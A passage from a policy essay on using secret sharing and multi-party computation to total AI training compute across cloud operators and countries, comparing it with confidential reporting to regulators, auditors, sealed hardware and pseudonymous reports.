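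### What the preparations would involve

Aggregating compute usage would require a much smaller calculation than the 2008 Danish auction, which processed about 9 million numbers. Legal preparation would probably take longer than the programming. The Estonian tax prototype took three and a half months of developer work in total, while more than a year passed between the data protection ruling and the signed agreement for the later study of students. *Applying Secure Multi-party Computation in Practice* lists contracts and negotiations with the data protection agency among the requirements of that study. Operators would also have to agree on who may inspect the program and who is liable for a leak.

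Someone also has to look after the keys. In Denmark, a representative of each organization kept its key on a password-protected USB stick and inserted it to start the calculation. In Boston, the council stored its key and needed it at the end to remove the masks. If the council had lost the key, employers would have had to resubmit their data. A compute scheme would need named key holders, substitutes and a rehearsed procedure for replacing a lost key.

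Changes are difficult once a count has begun. Boston's sessions usually last two weeks, and the university must write the code for any new question beforehand. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that the developers recommend a small pilot with invented data or a few participants. Operators could run a pilot with made-up figures known to everyone, which would let them check the total and find differences in how they apply the accounting rules. Some of the figures should be deliberately wrong, with a misplaced decimal point or chip-hours in place of operations, to test whether the software catches such errors before adding the figures to the total.

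## Operators and regulators in different countries

The Danish, Estonian and Boston projects each took place in one country, where all the participants answered to the same courts, but a developer can buy compute in several countries. Suppose operators A and B are American, C is French and D is Malaysian. American authorities can demand records covering 73 units, French authorities 20 and Malaysian authorities 15, so no government can establish from its own operators' records that the developer has passed 100 units.

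### Rules, audits and penalties

The governments would have to agree on accounting rules before anyone could add the figures. C's 20 units came from a later round of training, so if France told C to count only pre-training, C would enter 0 and the total would fall to 88. The governments wouldn't have to agree on a compute threshold, since the computing parties can check one hidden total against several thresholds and send each result only to the regulator that needs it.

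Audits are harder to arrange. A French inspector has no right to enter A's data center in Virginia and would have to rely on an American inspector, whose government may want A's customer to succeed. It would be safer to hold a joint audit, in which A publishes a commitment to its records, the French inspector chooses which entries to check, and both inspectors examine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to a precedent in nuclear arms control, where inspectors have worked in other countries' facilities for decades under constant escort.

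If D enters a false figure, only Malaysia can easily punish it. Other governments can pressure Malaysia through sanctions or export controls, but they first have to decide whether the Malaysian government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that stayed silent about something it should have noticed would then come under suspicion.

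### What a government can compel

Suppose computing parties in the United States, France and Japan each hold one additive share of every figure. An American court that orders the American party to hand over its share of C's figure gets a random number. Reading the figure would require all three governments to act. The same is true of a split decryption key if decryption requires all three key holders, but if any two can decrypt, two governments are enough.

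This arrangement protects operators only from foreign governments. The United States can still order A to produce its invoices, whatever happens to the shares.

The location of a server matters less than who controls it. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to comply with valid orders for data they control, wherever they store it. If the three computing parties rented servers from American companies in Frankfurt, Tokyo and São Paulo, one government could demand all the shares. Encrypting stored shares would help, but a server usually has to decrypt them to compute with them. Deleting the shares after each count would also help, unless a court had already ordered the company to keep them.

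Allied governments may cooperate to obtain shares. Under agreements based on the CLOUD Act, British and Australian investigators of serious crimes can send orders directly to American companies, and American investigators can send them to British and Australian companies. Intelligence agencies that already exchange material could also pool shares without involving a court. Adding a computing party in a rival country would make such cooperation much less likely, but that country could then block every count.

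Some laws forbid companies from complying with foreign demands. France's blocking statute prohibits companies from supplying economic or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through treaty channels. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that this law did not prevent American courts from ordering disclosure, so C could face penalties in France for disclosing information and in the United States for refusing. An agreement between the two governments would remove this conflict.

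China's Data Security Law bars organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Sending "important data" abroad also requires a government security assessment. Chinese officials decide what is important, so a Chinese operator would be wise to ask them before sending even random-looking shares to a foreign regulator's server.

### Whether a share is regulated data

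Regulators have considered this question mainly for personal data. A company's compute figures usually aren't personal data, although the customer records behind them may name directors and owners. Their guidance still gives some idea of how authorities might treat secret shares of compute figures.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has issued recommendations on sending personal data to countries with weaker protection. EDPB (2021) accepts splitting the data among processors in different jurisdictions as an effective safeguard if no piece identifies anyone and the protocol withstands malicious parties. There must also be no evidence that the countries' authorities work together to obtain all the pieces, and no single authority can have the power to demand them all. Three servers under American control would fail the last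 condition. For encrypted data, an EDPB draft required the keys to stay with the exporter or with a trusted entity in the European Economic Area or another place whose data protection the EU considers adequate.

Immuta's *The Technical Fix for International Data Transfers a Word of Caution* (2023) argues that split processing does not easily make it lawful to analyze data abroad. The Estonian ruling on the study of students' tax records reached the opposite conclusion. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for every recipient, since some cannot identify anyone. That reasoning supports treating a single share as unregulated, at least while its holder cannot obtain the others.

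The result needs to be assessed separately from the inputs. The ICO tells organizations that use personal data in MPC to check whether the output is also personal information. A yes-or-no answer about a company's compute use would seldom be personal information, but it could still be a trade secret. Operators would need written decisions from the authorities in each country before the first count.

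### When two governments want the answer

If an American and a Chinese regulator each ran one of two servers, one of them could learn that the total was "above" and stop before the other found out. Cleve's result on coin flips rules out a general cryptographic remedy for two servers. A neutral body could help, though, without seeing any shares of the operators' figures:

1. The neutral body picks a random bit, say 1, publishes a commitment to it and enters it into the protocol as shares.
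2. The servers add it to the hidden answer, where 1 means "above" and 0 means "below". Here 1 + 1 = 2, which wraps to 0 because the arithmetic is modulo 2. Both governments receive this 0, which tells them nothing.
3. Once both confirm that they have it, the neutral body publishes its bit. Each government adds 0 and 1 and learns that the answer is "above".

A government that quits during step 2 gains nothing. The neutral body could still withhold its bit from both governments or reveal it early to one of them, so the governments have to trust it to be fair. They do not have to trust it with the operators' figures, although they would if it ran a third server in a scheme where any two servers could reconstruct those figures.

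A government that quits only when the total is "above" also reveals that result to the other side. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation practice can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and a compute agreement could adopt the same presumption.

### Military and intelligence computing

Governments will probably insist on leaving out military and intelligence work. The EU's AI Act already exempts AI systems used exclusively for defense or national security. If 12 of A's 42 units were for a defense contract and A left them out, the total would be 96 and the answer would be "below". That might be correct under the agreement, but a government could also protect a favored developer by classifying its civilian training as defense work.

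An agreement could limit exempt computing to a fixed share of each operator's chips. The limit would have to be very low, since 12 units are only about 1% of what 100,000 H100s can compute in a year.

Operators could instead enter classified usage as shares, as they would any other figure. The number would stay secret, but foreign auditors could not inspect the records behind it. Commitments would at least prevent operators from changing their entries later. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that Richard Garwin proposed them in 1990 for declaring and verifying NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe. Operators could commit to classified usage now and open the entries to inspectors once they were no longer sensitive, although the training run would be long finished by then.

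### Satellites, statistics and money laundering

Satellite operators have a similar reason to compute across borders, because they want to avoid collisions but regard their satellites' exact paths as private. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu et al., 2016) presents a protocol that lets two operators calculate the chance of a collision without exchanging those paths. The calculation is far more complex than adding compute figures but took only a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. The security proof covers semi-honest operators, and the paper shows how to add message authentication codes to guard against cheating.

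Cybernetica, the Estonian company behind Sharemind, published its own version in 2015. *Decade of Advancement* (Valdma and Veskus, 2025) reports that the company is now improving the design in ShareSat, a project funded by the European Space Agency. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) used the agency's trajectory data to test a method for estimating positions between recorded points. Only one of the tested configurations was precise enough for both position and velocity. Satellite operators have a strong incentive to be honest because a false path could lose them a satellite, a risk that compute operators don't face when they enter false figures.

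The United Nations' PET (privacy-enhancing technologies) Lab has run trials among national statistical offices. Offices from Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Canada took part in its first pilot, announced in 2022. *National Statistics, Education and Transport*, a British government collection of examples, describes how the pilot used MPC and random noise to compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. This comparison resembles checking operators' figures against the developer's, but the pilot started with trade figures that were already public.

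Canada's office matched records with Italy's in February 2024 and with the US Census Bureau's in May. Each office kept its data on its own system, and a gateway run by the PET Lab connected them. According to OpenMined's *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy*, the person asking the question received only the number of matches, which was 813 in the American trial. Staff at each office reviewed the program before it ran and the result afterward, so privacy depended partly on their judgment. The Census Bureau's *A New Model for International Privacy Preserving Data Sharing* (2024) describes this stage as a test on artificial records, to be followed by work with real private data.

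The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, studied cross-border money laundering. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) created artificial payment data and tested four ways for banks to cooperate.

| Arrangement | Where payment data goes | Money launderers found |
|---|---|---|
| National pools | One server in each country | About 60% |
| Cross-border pool | One international server | About 75% |
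| National pools that train a shared model | One server in each country | About 70% |
| Banks that train a shared model | Nowhere; data stays at each bank | Slightly below 70% |

Keeping the data within each country therefore made the result about five percentage points worse than pooling it internationally. The project first tried to encrypt everything homomorphically, but the encrypted data became too large to process. It then encrypted only account identifiers and other personal details, and added noise to the payment records. It did not test MPC or private set intersection. A compute count involves so few numbers that all of them could be encrypted without adding noise, which would protect the figures across borders without making the total less accurate.

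The report also warns that encrypted personal data may still count as personal data, because someone with the key can identify people. A second phase began in July 2025 and is intended to test the approach in real-world conditions (Bank for International Settlements, 2025).

### Proposals for verifying AI treaties

Private aggregation rarely appears in recent work on international AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the measures in eight proposals. Five proposals include reporting of compute usage, and four include cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained. No category covers several operators jointly computing a total while keeping their individual figures private.

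The closest idea is compute accounting, which Baker and colleagues describe. Owners of large clusters declare what they ran, and inspectors use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips did. If the declared jobs explain nearly all of that work, little of it could have been a secret training run. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the declarations confidential with protected areas inside chips or a small computer cluster that both sides guard. One side supplies and secures the machines, while the other controls what information leaves. Several parties can combine secret data this way, but they must trust the hardware. Baker and colleagues consider current AI chips unlikely to be secure enough against a determined government.

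They also recognize that small violations can add up to a large one. When there are two places to hide computing, they suggest setting the limit for each at half the overall limit. With four operators, the limit would be 25 units each, since a developer that uses 100 units in total must get at least 25 from one of them. Nobody would have to add figures across borders, and both A and B would report the developer in the running example. However, this would cause false alarms, because a developer that bought 25 units from A and nothing elsewhere would also face an investigation. With ten operators, the limit would fall to 10 units.

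Other proposals concentrate on what happens inside a data center:

- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) designs a device that records a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides can trust. Finding undeclared clusters is outside its scope.
- Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also uses network taps, for agreements between rival states. Inspectors would check random samples of the records on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a possible later replacement.
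- Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers locating AI chips, ruling out large training runs on known chips, and confirming that safety tests are genuine.

These methods could supply the trustworthy figures that private aggregation lacks. Each country would verify its own data centers with foreign inspectors present, and the operators would then enter the verified figures into a joint count. Rival governments have the most to gain from MPC, but they are also the hardest to audit, so neither side would have much confidence in a private total of unverified figures.

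Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud billing records are ready now, but Ansari notes that they cover each provider separately and give no total across providers. The list also includes a different kind of joint cryptography, in which several governments must approve a training run before it can start. Ansari calls this speculative. There is no prototype, and nobody has settled what happens when one government fails to respond. A joint count would face the same problem if a computing party were absent, but the failure would delay an answer instead of stopping a company's work.

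Anyone running a joint count also has to know which operators exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but an operator as small as D could easily go undetected.

### One country acting alone

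Export licenses let one government impose conditions on foreign operators without a treaty. The United States can decide what to count, require records as a condition for receiving chips, and cut off an operator that lies. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 US rule on remote access covers American chips in foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the product, and binds later holders who had no part in the original sale.

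This power depends on foreign operators needing American technology. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies control the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, and cites a model suggesting that overly strict controls can speed up a rival's own chip development, while overly lenient ones allow persistent evasion. Operators that use Chinese chips are already harder to reach this way.

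Other governments may also object to sending their companies' customer figures to the US government, and a French or Malaysian regulator would have no right to see the result. The United States could reduce both problems by making participation in a private count a license condition. C and D would then send shares to computing parties in several countries, and each regulator could receive an answer for its own threshold. But an American regulator that can demand the invoices has little reason to accept only a yes-or-no answer, unless foreign governments make that a condition of their cooperation.

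## Whether confidential reporting to a regulator would be enough

If one regulator has authority over all four operators, an official could collect their figures in confidence and add them in a spreadsheet, with no computing parties, keys or proofs. The case for cryptography depends on what it would add to this arrangement.

### What an official with a spreadsheet can do

Suppose the official also asks the developer to declare its purchases, and the developer understates what it bought from D.

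| Operator | Operator's report | Developer's declaration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 42 |
| B | 31 | 31 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| D | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 108 | 98 |

The official can see that the operators' total is above the threshold, that the developer's is below it, and that the whole difference comes from D. She can ask D for its invoices the same day. If an audit finds that the operators assumed too high a utilization, she can correct the total. If A's records show that its 42 units went into two unrelated models, she can count them separately, as the European and Californian laws require. A private count allows these steps only if its designers planned for them.

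American futures markets have relied on confidential reporting to a regulator for decades. A trader can hold positions through several brokers, none of whom sees all of them. Brokers send the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) daily reports on customers whose positions exceed a set size, and the agency combines accounts under common control to find each trader's total. It publishes weekly totals for groups of traders, and only for markets with at least 20 large traders. The CFTC handles a problem very close to compute structuring by reading the brokers' figures directly.

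Bank supervisors and tax offices hold equally sensitive business secrets, and so does the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, companies applying to export these chips must show that the chips they export will have no more than half the total performance of those they ship to American customers. The agency already receives information about chip companies' sales. Reporting on customers would not be entirely new to operators either, since laws on child abuse material require compute suppliers to report some of what they find, as Heim and colleagues point out.

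### Powers to demand figures and duties to protect them

Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission can ask the developer for its total, but Article 91 gives it no power over an operator that only rented out the chips. Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate models, appoint independent experts to help, and fine developers that refuse. Making operators report would probably take new European legislation, whether they sent their figures openly or as secret shares.

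Article 78 of the EU AI Act already requires authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, to request only data that is "strictly necessary", and to delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. A critique on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) argues that the article favors companies, because the Act does not define "strictly necessary" and a company can often block access just by asserting that something is a trade secret. Operators could use the same phrase to argue for a private count, since their individual figures are not strictly necessary if a yes or no is enough to enforce the law. The Commission could reply that it needs the figures to detect false reports, which seems to me the stronger argument.

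U.S. export-control law gives BIS broad access to company information. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* lets the Commerce Secretary demand records from anyone subject to that law, issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The department must withhold companies' reports from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Under such a rule, the U.S. Court of Appeals (1987) upheld the department's refusal to name the holders of licenses to export to the Soviet Union. The D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003) describes a later dispute in which the department released totals for each country and withheld the details. That compromise would be riskier for compute, because a published total for one developer can expose a single operator's figure.

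An agency outside export control would have to rely on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act to keep companies' reports confidential. The Act lets anyone request government records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains how the test for "confidential" changed in 2019. A newspaper had asked how much was spent in food stamps at each of about 321,000 shops. A trial court ordered the release because the government had not shown that releasing the figures would cause substantial competitive harm. The Agriculture Department did not plan to appeal, so a grocery trade group took over the case and won in the Supreme Court. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

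Operators' figures should pass this test if the reporting law includes such a promise. But AI developers and operators have published the sizes of many contracts, and they can hardly call those sizes confidential.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, would probably not prevent a regulator from collecting compute usage records. Under the third-party doctrine, it does not cover information that people voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1979 to the phone numbers a person dials, which it distinguished from the content of the calls. In *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs like phone numbers, but a customer's encrypted data like the content of calls.

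The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but courts usually accept duties to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. In Lu's view, a duty to report how much compute a training run used would pass. A duty to judge whether a model could help criminals might not, and a duty to write software that breaks customers' encryption probably would not. Compute reporting would be a harder case if operators had to inspect customers' work to distinguish training from inference. A private count would not remove that difficulty, because the operator labels the job before the protocol starts.

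American operators face another restriction because federal law generally prohibits them from voluntarily giving customers' content or records to the government, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a release from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office. The Cloud Security Act would let them tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Moolenaar, the cosponsor, said the bill would require companies to verify users' identities, but the release describes the reports as voluntary. The U.S. House of Representatives' official record, *Cloud Security Act* (2026), shows that the sponsors introduced the bill on 30 June and that it went to the Judiciary Committee.

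The bill might produce a tip about a suspicious Chinese customer, but it would not produce regular totals, especially for an American developer whose business an operator wants to keep. A compulsory count would probably need its own exception to the ban on disclosure, even if the operators sent only secret shares, because the total would still come from customers' records.

### Reasons to keep the figures from the regulator

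Hackers sometimes break into government systems. In 2016 hackers entered the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and obtained companies' results before publication, which traders then traded on for profit. In 2020 Russian intelligence used a tampered update to SolarWinds software to penetrate agencies including the Commerce Department, which contains BIS. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the Commerce Secretary's email. Employees and contractors can leak data too. A contractor for the US tax authority copied the tax records of thousands of wealthy Americans and gave them to journalists. He was sentenced to five years in prison in 2024.

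With secret sharing, an intruder has to break into several organizations before they delete their shares. But four numbers per developer are also easy to protect in readable form. An agency could keep them on a computer with no internet connection, as the Massachusetts researchers did with employers' forms, and delete them after each check. The risk of a breach is a better argument for private screening, because an agency looking for unknown developers without cryptography would need every operator's list of large customers. Those lists would be a much more attractive target than a few totals.

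A second concern is that the government might use the figures for other purposes. Under the export-control statute, officials must share information relevant to enforcement with other enforcement agencies and may share it more widely case by case. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, which interprets an earlier statute, concluded that the Commerce Department could give such information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Congressional committees can also demand the information, and a full committee can decide to publish it. In 2011, a senator's office gave the press confidential CFTC data on traders' positions in oil.

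Congress can write stricter rules. The U.S. Code exempts census data from the sharing duty and leaves tax returns under their own secrecy law. A compute law could protect operators' figures in the same way, at much lower cost than a cryptographic system. But legislatures can also withdraw such protection. Congress suspended the secrecy of census data in 1942, and the following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington. Protection against such a reversal is probably the best argument for cryptography within a single country. Once one computing party in an additive scheme has deleted its shares, the figures can't be recovered from the remaining shares, even if the law changes. If operators report in a spreadsheet instead, one agency has to delete every copy to achieve the same protection.

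Antitrust law is a weaker argument than it first appears. An article on Just Security argues that legal uncertainty deters AI companies from sharing information about security threats. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July and sent to the Judiciary Committee, would offer some protection. According to Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), it would cover information-sharing through government centers and industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. According to the office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand and prove that they qualified, and they would remain liable for price-fixing. The listed risks include theft and distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), so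 whether a routine compute count would qualify is unclear.

These antitrust worries concern competitors exchanging information, which operators don't do when they report separately to an agency. A private count in which the operators jointly run a server would need more legal care than the spreadsheet, even though each operator would learn less than from an open exchange.

A cryptographic system could still be easier to get accepted politically, since operators may lobby less against a system that hides their ordinary business. But Estonia's tax board eventually got its unencrypted system, even though the president had earlier objected to such a database.

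A private count cannot hide everything from the authorities. A single false entry can change the result, so auditors have to open some records, including those of developers whose totals were reported as below the threshold. Operators would disclose records occasionally instead of routinely, which is some benefit, but less privacy than they might expect from a "private" count.

### Arrangements in between

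An independent auditor could act as the trusted person described earlier. The operators would show the auditor their figures and records, and the auditor would tell the regulator only "above" or "below". The auditor could also question odd figures and correct mistakes, which a protocol cannot do. Finding a suitable firm may be difficult because the large accounting firms earn fees from the operators. Ernst & Young has long audited both Amazon and Alphabet. Professionals also sometimes breach confidentiality. In Australia, a PwC partner who had advised the government in confidence on new tax rules passed the plans to colleagues, who used them to win clients.

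A program running in a processor's sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, can replace the auditor. Each operator checks signed evidence of which program is running, then sends its encrypted figure. The program can do anything ordinary software can, including the comparisons of job and traffic records that are laborious under MPC. But researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware. In 2018 they extracted secrets, including signing keys, from Intel's version. In 2025 several teams showed that someone with physical access could mount similar attacks on newer Intel and AMD systems by attaching a home-made device, costing about $1,000 or less, to the memory. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can fake the evidence that operators rely on. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against this kind of physical attack, so the machine would have to be kept where neither an operator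 nor the regulator could tamper with it.

Pseudonymous reports, as in Seferis and Fist's procedure, give the regulator usage figures with a code in place of the customer's name. For example, the regulator would see that customer 7153 had used 42, 31, 20 and 15 units, and could ask for the name because the total was 108. This protects small customers reasonably well, but the largest are easy to recognize from their size and from public contracts. The regulator would also see the operators' own figures in full. Removing the operators' names as well would leave it unable to audit anyone.

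The remaining option is to screen developers privately and demand records only for those above the threshold. The protocol reports which developers these are, and the regulator gets their records through either a legal request or the conditional release described earlier. If the regulator checks 300 developers, 12 are above the threshold, and auditors examine a random 5% of the rest, the regulator sees figures for about 26 developers instead of 300.

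| Arrangement | Who could read all the figures | Cost | Finding false reports | Evidence for enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | The agency | Lowest | Easiest; officials see every figure | Immediate |
| Independent auditor | The auditor | Moderate, mostly staff time | Easy for the auditor | After the auditor hands over records |
| Sealed hardware | Anyone who breaks the hardware | Moderate, plus a guarded site | Needs programmed checks and audits | After a request or programmed release |
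| Pseudonymous reports | The agency, without customers' names | Low, plus issuing codes | Fairly easy | After operators supply the name |
| Private screening, then disclosure | Computing parties that collude | Highest to set up | Needs commitments and audits | After a request or programmed release |

### When each is the better choice

In a country with one capable agency and effective secrecy laws, confidential reporting is enough. It is the best option for named queries about the few developers known to train the largest models, because the answers would surprise no one. It would also be the sensible way to start, since neither operators nor regulators have yet agreed on accounting rules, and mistakes are much easier to find while someone can see the numbers.

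An auditor is preferable when operators distrust the agency but can agree on a firm, and when the figures need a lot of human judgment. Sealed hardware suits complex job matching if a neutral body can guard the machine. It could also further protect an MPC system, with each computing party running its program in its own sealed environment. Pseudonymous reports suit a regulator that wants to study general trends and does not object to learning each operator's sales.

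Private screening becomes worthwhile when the regulator wants to search many operators' customer lists but has no interest in most of the customers on them. The threshold also has to be well above what one operator normally supplies. In the running example, California's threshold meets this condition but Europe's does not.

The need for a private count is greatest where the operators have no common regulator, and it can be combined there with confidential reporting. The American agency would collect and audit A's and B's figures in confidence, and the French and Malaysian agencies would do the same with C's and D's. The agencies would then enter their national subtotals of 73, 20 and 15 into a private count. Each government would keep its ordinary powers over its own companies, and no foreign official would see an individual operator's figure. The Americans would learn from the answer "above"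 that the other two countries had together supplied at least 27 units. However, an agency could understate its subtotal to protect a favored company, so the governments would still need some right to inspect one another's records.
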